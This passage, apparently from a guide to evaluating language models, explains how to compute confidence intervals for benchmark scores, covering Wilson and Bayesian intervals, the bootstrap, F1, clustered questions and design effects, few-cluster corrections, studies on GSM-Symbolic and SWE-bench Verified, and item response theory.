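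With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. If the normal approximation were exact, a margin of 1.78 standard errors, rather than 1.96, would give that coverage. Coverage was even lower on smaller data sets. Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the stated level at all four sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

The comparison favours the Beta interval because the simulation drew true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew accuracies from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%, but kept the uniform prior for the analysis. The Beta intervals were then too wide on small data sets, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. Wilson's interval uses no prior, so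 its good result in the main simulation is more informative.

Anglin (2026) found a similar ranking in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, using fixed true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95 and samples of 10 to 250. The normal interval was among the least accurate, and the Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all improved on it.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, where each cluster's accuracy varied around the model's overall accuracy. Normal intervals had poor coverage on small data sets even with standard errors adjusted for clustering, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the stated coverage at every size. However, scores in the same simulated cluster were unusually highly correlated. The correlation between two of them was 1/(d + 1), or 1/2 when d = 1, where d is a parameter that controlled how much cluster accuracies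 varied and had an average of 1.

For two models tested on separate sets of questions, the normal interval for the difference in accuracy again contained the true difference far too rarely on small data sets, while intervals from Beta posteriors did well. When both models answered the same questions, all the non-Bayesian methods had coverage well below the nominal level on small data sets, including the normal interval that used the pairing. The paired normal interval was about as good as the Bayesian one when the two true accuracies were equal, but less reliable when they were far apart.

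These results do not invalidate Model A's interval, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal intervals work when a benchmark has thousands of questions. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, so evaluators should use methods that work for benchmarks of any size.

### What the bootstrap adds

Many evaluation programs compute standard errors by bootstrapping. For Model A, the program would draw 500 scores at random from the original 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all. It would then record the average and repeat the process perhaps 10,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the averages is the percentile bootstrap interval.

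When each question has one right-or-wrong score, this procedure gives almost the same interval as the normal approximation but takes more computation. Each draw has an 80% chance of being a one, so the number of ones in a resample follows a binomial distribution with n = 500 and p = 0.8. The resample averages therefore have the same standard deviation as before, 1.79 points, and the interval runs from about 76.4% to 83.4%. Resampling adds no information about how the model's answers might vary.

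If the model gets all 20 questions right, every resample consists of 20 ones, so the interval again has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues saw this in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and from the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. In their simulations, bootstrap intervals had about the same poor coverage as normal-approximation intervals.

Anglin proposes adding a few invented rows before resampling, in equal numbers of ones and zeros. For 20 right out of 20, adding one of each gives a lower limit of 86%, and adding two of each gives 79%. The added rows keep the interval from shrinking to a single point at 100%, but the lower limit depends heavily on how many the analyst adds. Wilson's interval makes a similar adjustment without requiring the analyst to choose its size.

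Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or scores.

### Partial credit

The binomial methods do not apply to questions that earn partial credit. Written out, the standard error based on the sample variance of the scores is

SE = √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1))),

where sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average. Suppose a grader had given 350 of 500 answers full credit, 100 half credit and 50 none. The average is still 80%, but the standard error is 1.48 points instead of 1.79.

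The formula for right-or-wrong scores overstates the error when some scores are strictly between 0 and 1. A number in this range is larger than its square, while 0 and 1 equal theirs, so the average of s² is at most s̄. The variance is therefore at most s̄(1 − s̄), with equality only if every score is 0 or 1.

For small tests with several grades, a Bayesian analyst can extend the Beta method. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives each question a probability for every grade and defines the quantity to estimate as the average of the grades' values, weighted by those probabilities. If the questions are independent and each is answered once, the analyst can add one to the count of each grade and use the totals as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the Beta distribution to more than two categories.

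### F1 scores

F1 combines precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that it finds. Some reading benchmarks compute an F1 score for each answer from the words it shares with the reference answer. Their overall score is the average of these fractions, so the partial-credit formula applies.

In classification tasks, evaluators usually compute a single F1 from the totals:

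F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. This is a ratio of counts, so it has no column of item scores to average. Bowyer and colleagues derive its approximate standard error by the delta method, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near the observed value:

SE = √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)/(2TP + FP + FN)).

Suppose a model checks 500 texts for a rare feature and produces 40 true positives, 10 false positives, 10 false negatives and 440 true negatives. Its F1 is 80/100, or 80%, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 × 1.2/100), or 4.4 points. The usual formula with 80% and n = 500 would give 1.79 points, which is far too small because F1 does not depend on the 440 true negatives.

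The delta method also gives an interval of zero width when F1 is perfect. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than stated, while the coverage of Bayesian intervals was close to the stated level. To compute the Bayesian interval, an analyst adds one to each of the four confusion-matrix counts, draws sets of proportions from the resulting Dirichlet distribution, calculates F1 for each set and takes the middle 95% of the F1 values.

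### Averages over categories

Developers often average scores by category so that the largest category doesn't dominate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an overall score that gives equal weight to each category, such as safety or instruction-following, and equal weight to each evaluation within a category. If category c has score s̄_c, standard error SE_c and weight w_c, and the weights sum to one, then the weighted average and its standard error are

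S = Σ w_c s̄_c and SE(S) = √(Σ w_c² SE_c²).

The second formula requires the categories to be independent. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same calculation for image tasks in three categories, with a binomial variance for each task.

Suppose Model A's benchmark had 400 factual questions, of which the model got 340 right (85%), and 100 inference questions, of which it got 60 right (60%).

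| | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 85% | 1.79 points |
| Inference questions | 60% | 4.90 points |
| Average weighted by number of questions | 80% | 1.73 points |
| Average with equal weights | 72.5% | 2.61 points |

Equal weighting changes both the quantity being estimated and the precision of the estimate. The inference questions are a fifth of the benchmark but contribute 88% of the variance of the equal-weight average. Doubling their number would cut the standard error to 1.95 points, while doubling the number of factual questions would cut it only to 2.53.

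Weighting the two categories by size gives a standard error of 1.73 points, slightly less than Model A's usual 1.79. The lower figure assumes that every version of the benchmark would have the same 400-to-100 split. If the split could vary, the difference between the category scores would add variance and bring the standard error back to 1.79.

Perfect scores are again a problem when categories are very small. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath, which then had about 300 advanced mathematics problems, was divided into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. If a model gets both problems in a category right, that category adds nothing to the normal standard error of an equal-weight average. Beta posteriors avoid the zero, but a uniform prior pulls the estimate for each tiny category towards 50%, which can substantially bias the overall score. Merging the smallest categories,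 or reporting them as counts, avoids relying on either method.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* computes intervals for differences between models by resampling tasks 10,000 times and repeating the averaging procedure each time. Miller reserves the bootstrap for complicated scores like this one. The report notes that the intervals leave out variation from retraining the model, systematic grading errors, and uncertainty in the reference scores used to put the evaluations on one scale.

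## Questions that share a source

Model A's benchmark asks five questions about each of 100 passages. The basic formula treats them as 500 independent draws, but if the model mistakes who is speaking in a story, it may get three or four of the five questions about that story wrong for the same reason. The first few answers about a passage therefore partly predict the rest, so five questions on one passage provide less information than five questions on separate passages.

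If the model's answers to the five questions on each passage were independent, the benchmark would hold 500 independent observations, with the usual standard error of 1.79 points. If the model always got all five right or all five wrong, four of the five answers would be redundant, leaving only 100 independent observations and a standard error of √(0.16/100) = 4.0 points.

An evaluator can find out where a real result lies by counting the right answers on each passage. Suppose Model A's 400 right answers are spread across the passages as follows.

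| Right answers on the passage | Passages for Model A | Passages expected if questions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53 | 33 |
| 4 | 18 | 41 |
| 3 | 14 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

Model A got every question right on more passages than we would expect if the questions were independent. It also got at most one question right on seven passages, compared with about one expected under independence.

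### The cluster-robust standard error

A cluster is a group of items with a common source, such as the five questions on one passage. The variance of a sum of scores equals the sum of their variances plus the covariances between all pairs. The basic formula leaves out the covariances, which are zero when the questions are independent. If the passages are drawn independently but questions on the same passage are not independent of each other, the analyst has to add back the covariances between those questions.

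Miller estimates them from the scores themselves. Let sᵢ꜀ be the score on question i of passage c, and s̄ the average over all n questions. The clustered variance is

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄).

The term with the squares is the basic variance. Each of Model A's right answers is 0.2 above the average and each wrong one is 0.8 below it, so the squares add to 400 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.64 = 80. Dividing by 500² and taking the square root gives the familiar standard error of 1.79 points.

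The triple sum runs over pairs of questions on the same passage. With a mean score of 0.8, two right answers contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, two wrong answers contribute 0.64, and one of each contributes −0.16. For unrelated questions, these products cancel on average. When the model tends to get questions on the same passage right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

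The two terms combine into a shorter expression:

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c (t_c − m_c s̄)²,

where t_c is the number of right answers on passage c and m_c is the number of questions on it. At an average of 80%, Model A would get four questions right on every passage. A passage with five or three right answers therefore adds 1 to the sum, one with two adds 4, one with a single right answer adds 9, and one with none adds 16. The total is

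53 + 14 + (8 × 4) + (5 × 9) + (2 × 16) = 176,

and the standard error is √176/500, or 2.65 points.

The formula makes no assumption about how the questions within a passage are related. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), it does require that the clusters be independent of one another and that the analyst know which observation belongs to which cluster. The analyst therefore needs passage labels as well as the zero or one recorded for each question.

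An analyst can also bootstrap by resampling whole passages, keeping each passage's questions together. The Python library *evalci* (2026) takes this approach. For Model A, each resample would contain 100 passages drawn with replacement, and the averages would again have a standard deviation of about 2.65 points. Resampling individual questions would separate those that share a passage, and the standard deviation would again be 1.79 points.

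### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), is the correlation between the scores of two questions in the same cluster. It is also the share of the score variance that lies between clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows the connection with a simple model. Each score is the sum of an overall mean, a random effect for its passage with variance τ², and a separate random error with variance σ². Two questions on the same passage share only the passage effect, so their covariance is τ² and their correlation is τ²/(τ² + σ²).

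If every cluster has m questions, each of the n questions forms m − 1 ordered pairs with others in its cluster. Writing v for the variance of a single score, the variance of the average is

(1/n²) × [nv + n(m − 1)ρv] = (v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish made standard in survey sampling. Clustering multiplies the variance by this factor, and so multiplies the standard error by its square root.

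For Model A, the cross-products add up to 176 − 80 = 96. There are 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 ordered pairs, so the average covariance is 96/2,000 = 0.048. Dividing by the variance of 0.16 gives ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error rises from 1.79 points to 1.79 × √2.2 = 2.65, and the 95% interval widens from 76.5%–83.5% to 74.8%–85.2%. Model A's 500 questions give as much information about its accuracy as 500/2.2, or about 227, independent questions. With 227 in place of 500, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 74.3% to 84.7%.

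Evaluators can also use the design effect to decide how best to spend money on new questions. The following figures still assume a score of 80% and a ρ of 0.3.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 passages, 1 question each | 500 | 1.79 points |
| 100 passages, 5 questions each | 500 | 2.65 points |
| 100 passages, 10 questions each | 1,000 | 2.43 points |
| 200 passages, 5 questions each | 1,000 | 1.88 points |
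| 100 passages, unlimited questions | Unlimited | 2.19 points |

Doubling the number of questions per passage barely reduces the standard error, and no number of questions on the same 100 passages would bring it below 2.19 points. Doubling the number of passages reduces it to 1.88 points.

#### Miller's measurements

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, RACE-H and MGSM. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage. MGSM consists of school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages.

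| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Basic standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The ratio for DROP corresponds to a design effect of about 9.3, so its 9,622 questions are equivalent to roughly 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, an analyst who ignored which questions share a passage would understate the standard error by only a tenth. The difference is partly due to cluster size, since DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three. If clusters were equal in size, the ratios would imply a ρ of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. The MGSM value is close to the 0.3 invented for Model A. The DROP value is probably too high, because unequal cluster sizes also raise the design effect.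 Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading tests were probably too narrow.

Mandujano Reyes found ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 in simulations with 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions. Clusters accounted for 30% to 60% of the variance on an underlying scale of ability and difficulty. The correlation between the observed zeros and ones was smaller, so the underlying share is the wrong value to use in the design effect. In an earlier version of the experiment, software that fits random effects could estimate the cluster variance as zero when right-or-wrong data were weakly clustered. The direct formula does not require fitting such a model.

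### When to cluster

A positive ρ does not by itself justify a clustered standard error. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2023) that analysts should cluster when the sampling was clustered or treatments were assigned by cluster. Their simplest counterexample is a random sample of individuals from a country. Incomes are correlated within regions, and clustering by region would give a larger standard error. But the individuals were sampled independently, so the ordinary formula is correct and the clustered interval is needlessly wide.

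Clustered standard errors can be much too large. Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect of attending college on earnings from census records of 2.6 million Americans. Clustering by state made the standard error about 23 times as large as the ordinary one, while the method they propose made it about three times as large. They also show that a sample contains no information about whether its sampling was clustered, so the analyst has to know how the data were produced.

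An evaluator can apply this rule to a benchmark by imagining that its creators make a new edition. If they would pick new passages, the evaluator should cluster by passage. If they would keep the old passages because only those are of interest, the choice of questions would be the only source of sampling error.

If an evaluator compares two prompts on 100 passages with five questions each, using one prompt for 50 randomly chosen passages and the other prompt for the rest, all five questions on a passage get the same prompt. Because of this clustered assignment, the standard error of the difference between the prompts' scores has to allow for clustering by passage, even if the questions themselves were a random sample.

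#### Passages, translations and templates

Test writers choose a passage and then write several questions about it, so a new edition of the test would usually have new passages.

Translations of the same problem also share a source. MGSM's 2,500 rows contain 250 problems, each repeated across languages, and a hard problem remains hard in most of them, so the analyst should cluster by problem. This gives an interval for other problems in the same languages. Generalizing to other languages too requires accounting for the sampling of languages. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two-way clustering for such data, which adds the variance clustered by problem to the variance clustered by language and subtracts the part that both include. However, MGSM has about ten languages, which is a weak basis for statements about languages in general.

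Some benchmarks generate many versions of a question from a template by changing details such as names and numbers. The template is then the source. If several templates come from one original question, that question is the source, because all the resulting versions share its logic.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) gives an example at temperature zero. Akimitsu wrote 60 economics problems in four versions each, varying whether the prompt included an irrelevant passage and whether it requested an explanation. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points after clustering by both problem and model. Treating all the responses as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 points. For estimates about one particular model, Akimitsu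 clusters only by problem because there is no sample of models.

When sources are nested, as templates are within original questions, the analyst has to choose the level at which to cluster. MacKinnon and colleagues report that clustering too finely makes tests reject true null hypotheses far too often, and that the problem gets worse as the number of observations per cluster grows. Clustering too coarsely loses precision and can produce false rejections when there are few clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two rules of thumb, clustering at the coarsest feasible level and clustering at the level that gives the largest standard error. The second is safer with few clusters, because clustered standard errors are then often too small. But both rules can lead to the unnecessary clustering that Abadie and colleagues warn about, so they are best kept for cases where how the benchmark was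 built doesn't determine the level.

#### Repositories, subjects and strata

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories. A reader should treat these as clusters drawn from a large population when estimating how well a model fixes bugs in Python projects in general, but as strata when interested only in those 12 projects.

Strata are groups that would all appear in every version of the benchmark, with shares fixed by design. The finite-population correction, applied to sources instead of questions, covers both cases. If the sample contains t of the T sources in the population, and the sources' true accuracies have variance σ_b², then with equal weights the differences between sources contribute

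(1 − t/T) × σ_b²/t

to the variance of the score. With a very large population of sources, nearly the full variance between them counts. If the sample includes every source, only the variation between questions within each source remains.

Academic subjects are usually strata, because a new edition of a test would normally cover the same subjects rather than draw new ones at random. Mandujano Reyes randomly sampled 1,497 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, keeping each of its 14 subjects at its original share. The paper calls this design clustered by subject, but under the rule of Abadie and colleagues the subjects are strata, because the sampling plan guaranteed that all of them would appear.

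Treating categories as strata or as clusters can give very different standard errors. In the invented split of Model A's benchmark into 400 factual questions (85% right) and 100 inference questions (60% right), the strata formula gives 1.73 points. The cluster formula gives √(20² + 20²)/500, or 5.7 points, because the model got 20 more factual questions and 20 fewer inference questions right than the 320 and 80 expected at its overall rate of 80%. The cluster formula counts the greater difficulty of inference questions, a permanent feature of the benchmark, as sampling error, as though the next edition might consist of two entirely different kinds of question.

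### Too few clusters

The cluster formula estimates the variance from one total per cluster, so its reliability depends more on the number of clusters than on the number of questions. With few clusters, the estimate is noisy and too small on average, because the formula measures each cluster's deviation from an average that includes that cluster. For G clusters of equal size, the formula gives on average a fraction (G − 1)/G of the true variance. That is 99% for Model A's 100 passages and 50% for two passages. With a single cluster, the deviations add up to zero, so the standard error is zero whatever the model answered.

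Economists' rule of thumb calls for about 50 clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites this rule and puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues stress that cluster sizes also matter, because a sample dominated by a few unusually large clusters can behave like one with very few clusters.

The simplest correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1) and replaces 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 1.98 for 100 clusters, 2.26 for ten and 12.7 for two. Model A's interval hardly changes, moving to 74.7%–85.3%.

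A correction called CR2 adjusts each cluster according to its size. For a plain average, it divides the cluster's squared total by 1 − m_c/n, the share of questions outside that cluster. This doubles the squared total of a repository that supplies half the tasks, but barely changes that of one that supplies 2%. CR2 removes the bias completely only if the scores are independent with equal variance, so some bias remains when the data are strongly clustered. A related version, CV3, recomputes the result with each cluster left out in turn. MacKinnon and colleagues say that simulations typically find tests based on CV3 the most reliable, though they can be too cautious.

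They also recommend routinely running a wild cluster bootstrap. To test whether Model A's true accuracy could be 75%, the analyst subtracts 0.75 from every score. For each passage, with probability one half, the program reverses the signs of all five deviations together. It then recomputes the test statistic and repeats the procedure many times. If the real statistic is larger in absolute value than at least 95% of the simulated ones, the analyst rejects 75%. The confidence interval consists of all the accuracies that this test does not reject.

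This method also needs a minimum number of clusters. Five clusters allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign leaves the statistic's absolute value unchanged. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/32, or 6.25%, so the 95% interval cannot exclude any value.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation ρ, and to add a bias correction or a sensitivity analysis when there are few clusters. With only one or two clusters, a useful estimate of ρ has to come from other data.

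### Qiu's tests on real benchmarks

In the preprint *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) examines how well such a borrowed ρ works. Qiu repeatedly drew small evaluations from existing answers, varying the number of sources while keeping the number of problems fixed, and compared the actual spread of the scores with the spread the design effect predicted. The results differed qualitatively between benchmarks.

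| Benchmark | Grouping | Answers per problem | Typical ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | Template | Repeated sampled attempts | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repository | One attempt | 0.034 |
| MATH-500 | Subject and difficulty level | Repeated sampled attempts | 0.40 |

None of the three is a test of greedy single passes. SWE-bench Verified comes closest, with one attempt per task, but developers could submit results without using greedy decoding.

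#### GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic contains many versions of school mathematics problems. Qiu used 250 templates derived from 100 original questions and took 20 versions of each template. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted every version 64 times at temperature 0.6. Each simulated evaluation used 100 problems with 16 attempts per problem. The score was pass@1, here the average success rate over the attempts.

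| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the interval for independent items | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The score varied about three and a half times as much with ten templates as with 100, but the ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide. With ten templates, that interval contained the model's score on the full pool only about half the time, and two equally able models could easily differ by ten points. Resampling templates improved coverage, but ten templates were too few to bring it up to 95%.

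Qiu next estimated ρ from 15 original questions and applied it to the other 85. The design effect for ten versions per template is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the standard deviation should grow by a factor of 2.77. The measured factor was 3.52. The gap arose because the comparison evaluation's 100 templates were a large part of the available pool, which made its scores unusually stable. In two of the three difficulty groups, for instance, it drew 40 of 85 templates and 30 of 40. With the finite-population correction, the formula predicted a factor of 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high.

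To correct an interval after the evaluation, Qiu multiplied its width by 2.77 instead of 3.49, because the ordinary standard error also omits the finite-population correction. With ten templates, this raised coverage to 93%. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage reached only 76%.

An evaluator with one answer per problem should not use the value of 0.74 as is, because it comes from averaging 16 attempts, which removes most of the random variation within a template. Sampling one answer per problem would keep that variation and lower ρ. Greedy decoding would change the scores in a different way, which cannot be determined from these data.

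Qiu first separated pilot and test templates within each difficulty level, so most of the pilot's original questions reappeared in the test data as easier or harder versions. When he instead separated the templates by original question, the source these versions share, the results for pass@1 hardly changed, but coverage for pass@16 fell from 80% to 76%.

#### SWE-bench Verified

For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the public results of 129 submissions, each with one attempt at all 500 tasks. The median share of variance between repositories was only 0.034, but drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole benchmark still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Those 40 tasks therefore gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

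Small correlations matter more when clusters are large. If the 12 repositories each supplied the same number of tasks, about 42, a ρ of 0.034 would give the full benchmark a design effect of 1 + 40.7 × 0.034 = 2.4. That exceeds the 2.2 for Model A's passages, even though their ρ is nine times as high. A score of 80% would then have a standard error of 2.8 points as an estimate of performance on Python repositories in general. The actual standard error is larger because the repositories differ greatly in size.

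When the bootstrap resampled whole repositories, its coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. With only one repository, every resample contained the same repository, so the interval had no width. Ignoring the repositories gave 83% coverage in that case.

Widening the ordinary interval using a ρ estimated from ten other submissions gave coverage of 94% to 95%, even when all tasks came from a single repository. For 40 tasks from one repository, the estimated ρ of 0.037 widens the interval by a factor of about 1.6. Estimating ρ from three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as using ten. This correction requires no new runs when developers have published their results task by task.

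However, the borrowed value describes a typical submission, and the middle 90% of submissions had values from 0.007 to 0.073. For two repositories with 20 tasks each, these values would widen the interval by 6% to 55%, and an analyst can report both ends as a sensitivity check. Many submissions also share an underlying model, so they are not 129 independent tests of the method. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu tested only one model, so the study does not show whether a ρ from one model suits another there.

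Choosing repositories at random also lowered the average score by three to four points, because it gave small repositories more weight than their share of tasks. A wider interval accounts for extra variance but does not correct this bias.

#### MATH-500

MATH-500 has no labels for shared sources, so Qiu sorted its problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty level. Each simulated evaluation used all the problems from 12 of these groups. The standard deviation grew by a factor of 2.87, compared with the 3.14 predicted from the design effect. Widening the ordinary interval raised its coverage from 58% to 95%.

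The scores varied because some evaluations happened to contain more hard groups than others, so the good fit doesn't show that problems in the same group shared a hidden source. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels fixed, the ordinary interval covered the true value 99% of the time and needed no widening.

The design effect reflects any grouping that accounts for part of the variance, whatever the reason. If every edition of a test has the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, these act as strata, and an analyst should hold the mix fixed before estimating ρ. On SWE-bench Verified, much of the apparent similarity within repositories came from differences in difficulty. The median ρ fell from 0.034 to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for how often other submissions solved each task.

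## Item-level models from psychometrics

Qiu's last adjustment used how often other submissions solved each task, which Model A's column of zeros and ones does not show. A table of many models' answers to the same items holds much more of this information, and psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have long worked with such tables. Even with one answer per cell, their methods can estimate how hard each item is, find faulty answer keys and show that two models with equal scores fail on different questions, but they cannot determine whether a model would give the same answer twice.

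### Generalizability theory

*Item Response Theory* (Sijtsma and Junker, 2006) traces its subject back to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The true score is the average over imagined repetitions of the same test by the same person. By that definition, Model A's 80% contains no error, because a greedy model repeats its answers. In 1972, Cronbach and colleagues extended the theory into generalizability theory, which lets items, occasions and clusters each count as a source of variation and fits benchmarks much better.

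For a table of models by items, it splits the score of model k on item i into five parts:

sₖᵢ = μ + αₖ + βᵢ + γₖᵢ + εₖᵢ.

Here μ is the overall average, αₖ is how much better or worse model k does than the others, and βᵢ is how easy item i is for all of them. The interaction γₖᵢ is model k's particular strength or weakness on item i, and εₖᵢ is the random variation in a single answer. With only one answer per model on each item, γ and ε can't be separated, so an analyst can estimate only the variance of their sum, σ²_rem (the remainder).

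The calculation can be shown with just models A and B, whose scores differ on 55 of the 500 questions. The variance of the question-by-question difference is 0.1093. Each model contributes one remainder to the difference, so σ²_rem is half that variance, or 0.0547. The two models' average score on a question has a variance of 0.1235 across questions. This includes half of σ²_rem, and subtracting that half leaves an item variance σ²_item of 0.0962.

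| Purpose | Error variance | Standard error for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a model among others on the same items | σ²_rem/n | 1.05 points |
| Estimating its accuracy on the population of items | (σ²_item + σ²_rem)/n | 1.74 points |

A hard set of questions lowers every model's score by the same amount, so item difficulty drops out of a ranking but not out of an absolute score. The 1.74 points lie between the basic standard errors of 1.79 for A and 1.68 for B because the method gives both models a common figure. (All of this still treats the 500 questions as independent. An analyst could add passages as a further source of variation.)

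If an evaluator samples K answers per cell, the remainder shrinks to σ²_γ + σ²_ε/K, and the evaluator can estimate the two variances separately by comparing answers within a cell. Repeating greedy decoding does not shrink the remainder or separate the variances. When decoding is perfectly deterministic, ε is zero and the whole remainder is interaction, which more runs cannot reduce.

Generalizability theory also measures how well a benchmark separates models, by dividing the variance between models by the sum of that variance and σ²_rem/n. If the true accuracies on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 10 points, 500 questions like these give 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. If the standard deviation is one point, they give 0.48, and more than half of the variance in observed scores is error. Reliability is therefore a concern when comparing the closely matched models at the top of a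 leaderboard, but not when comparing a wide range of models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) argues more broadly that reliability is generally not a concern for benchmarks because they are so long.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Generalizability theory adds up effects on the scale of the score, which is awkward for zeros and ones because the sum can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Item response theory (IRT) instead models the probability of a right answer. In the one-parameter or Rasch model,

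P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The two-parameter model multiplies θ − b by a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

| Ability minus difficulty | Success rate if a = 1 | Success rate if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
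| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

Sijtsma and Junker list three assumptions behind most models of this kind: one dimension of ability is enough, higher ability never lowers the chance of success, and, once ability is known, the answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to another. Psychometricians call the last assumption local independence. Model A's benchmark probably violates it, because misreading one passage leads to several wrong answers.

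One language model's answers are not enough to fit an item-level model. Model A's answers give 500 zeros and ones, but fitting the Rasch model would require estimating 500 difficulties and an ability. The difficulties have to come from other language models' answers to the same questions, and as Federiakin notes, an evaluator tracking one custom model on a custom benchmark has a sample of one test taker.

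Once earlier models have fixed the item parameters, an analyst can estimate a new model's ability from one answer per item. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that satisfies

Σ aᵢuᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ),

where uᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The new model's answers enter only through the left side. In the Rasch model, where every a is 1, the left side is simply the number of right answers, so two models with equal scores on the same items get equal abilities, whichever questions they got right. In the two-parameter model each right answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination.

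When every language model answers the same items, an item's difficulty doesn't affect how much a right answer counts. Difficulty appears only on the right side of the equation, which is the same function of θ for every language model. Federiakin nevertheless lists greater credit for harder items as an advantage of psychometric models. Difficulty does matter when language models answer different items, or when the psychometric model allows for guessing.

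### Test information

The precision of an ability estimate depends on how quickly the right side of the equation changes with θ. Psychometricians measure this by the test information,

I(θ) = Σ aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ),

and the standard error of the estimated ability is approximately 1/√I(θ). An item contributes most, a²/4, when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. Suppose a model answers 200 items, all with a discrimination of 1 and all equally difficult.

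| | 50% success rate | 95% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test information | 50 | 9.5 |
| Standard error of ability | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Standard error of accuracy | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |

The standard error of ability more than doubles as the items get easier, while the standard error of accuracy falls by more than half. Both results are correct because accuracy changes little with ability when accuracy is near 100%. The slope of the curve is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but 0.0475 at 95%. In each column, the standard error of ability equals the standard error of accuracy divided by this slope, for instance 0.0154/0.0475 = 0.32.

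Under the Rasch model, a given difference in ability produces a smaller difference in scores near the ceiling. If one model answers 95% of some easy items correctly and another answers 97%, their abilities differ by 0.53. On harder items, where the first model succeeds half the time, the second would succeed 63% of the time. A small error in scores on the easy test therefore becomes a large error in estimated ability. An evaluator would need 1,053 items at a 95% success rate to match the information from 200 items at 50%.

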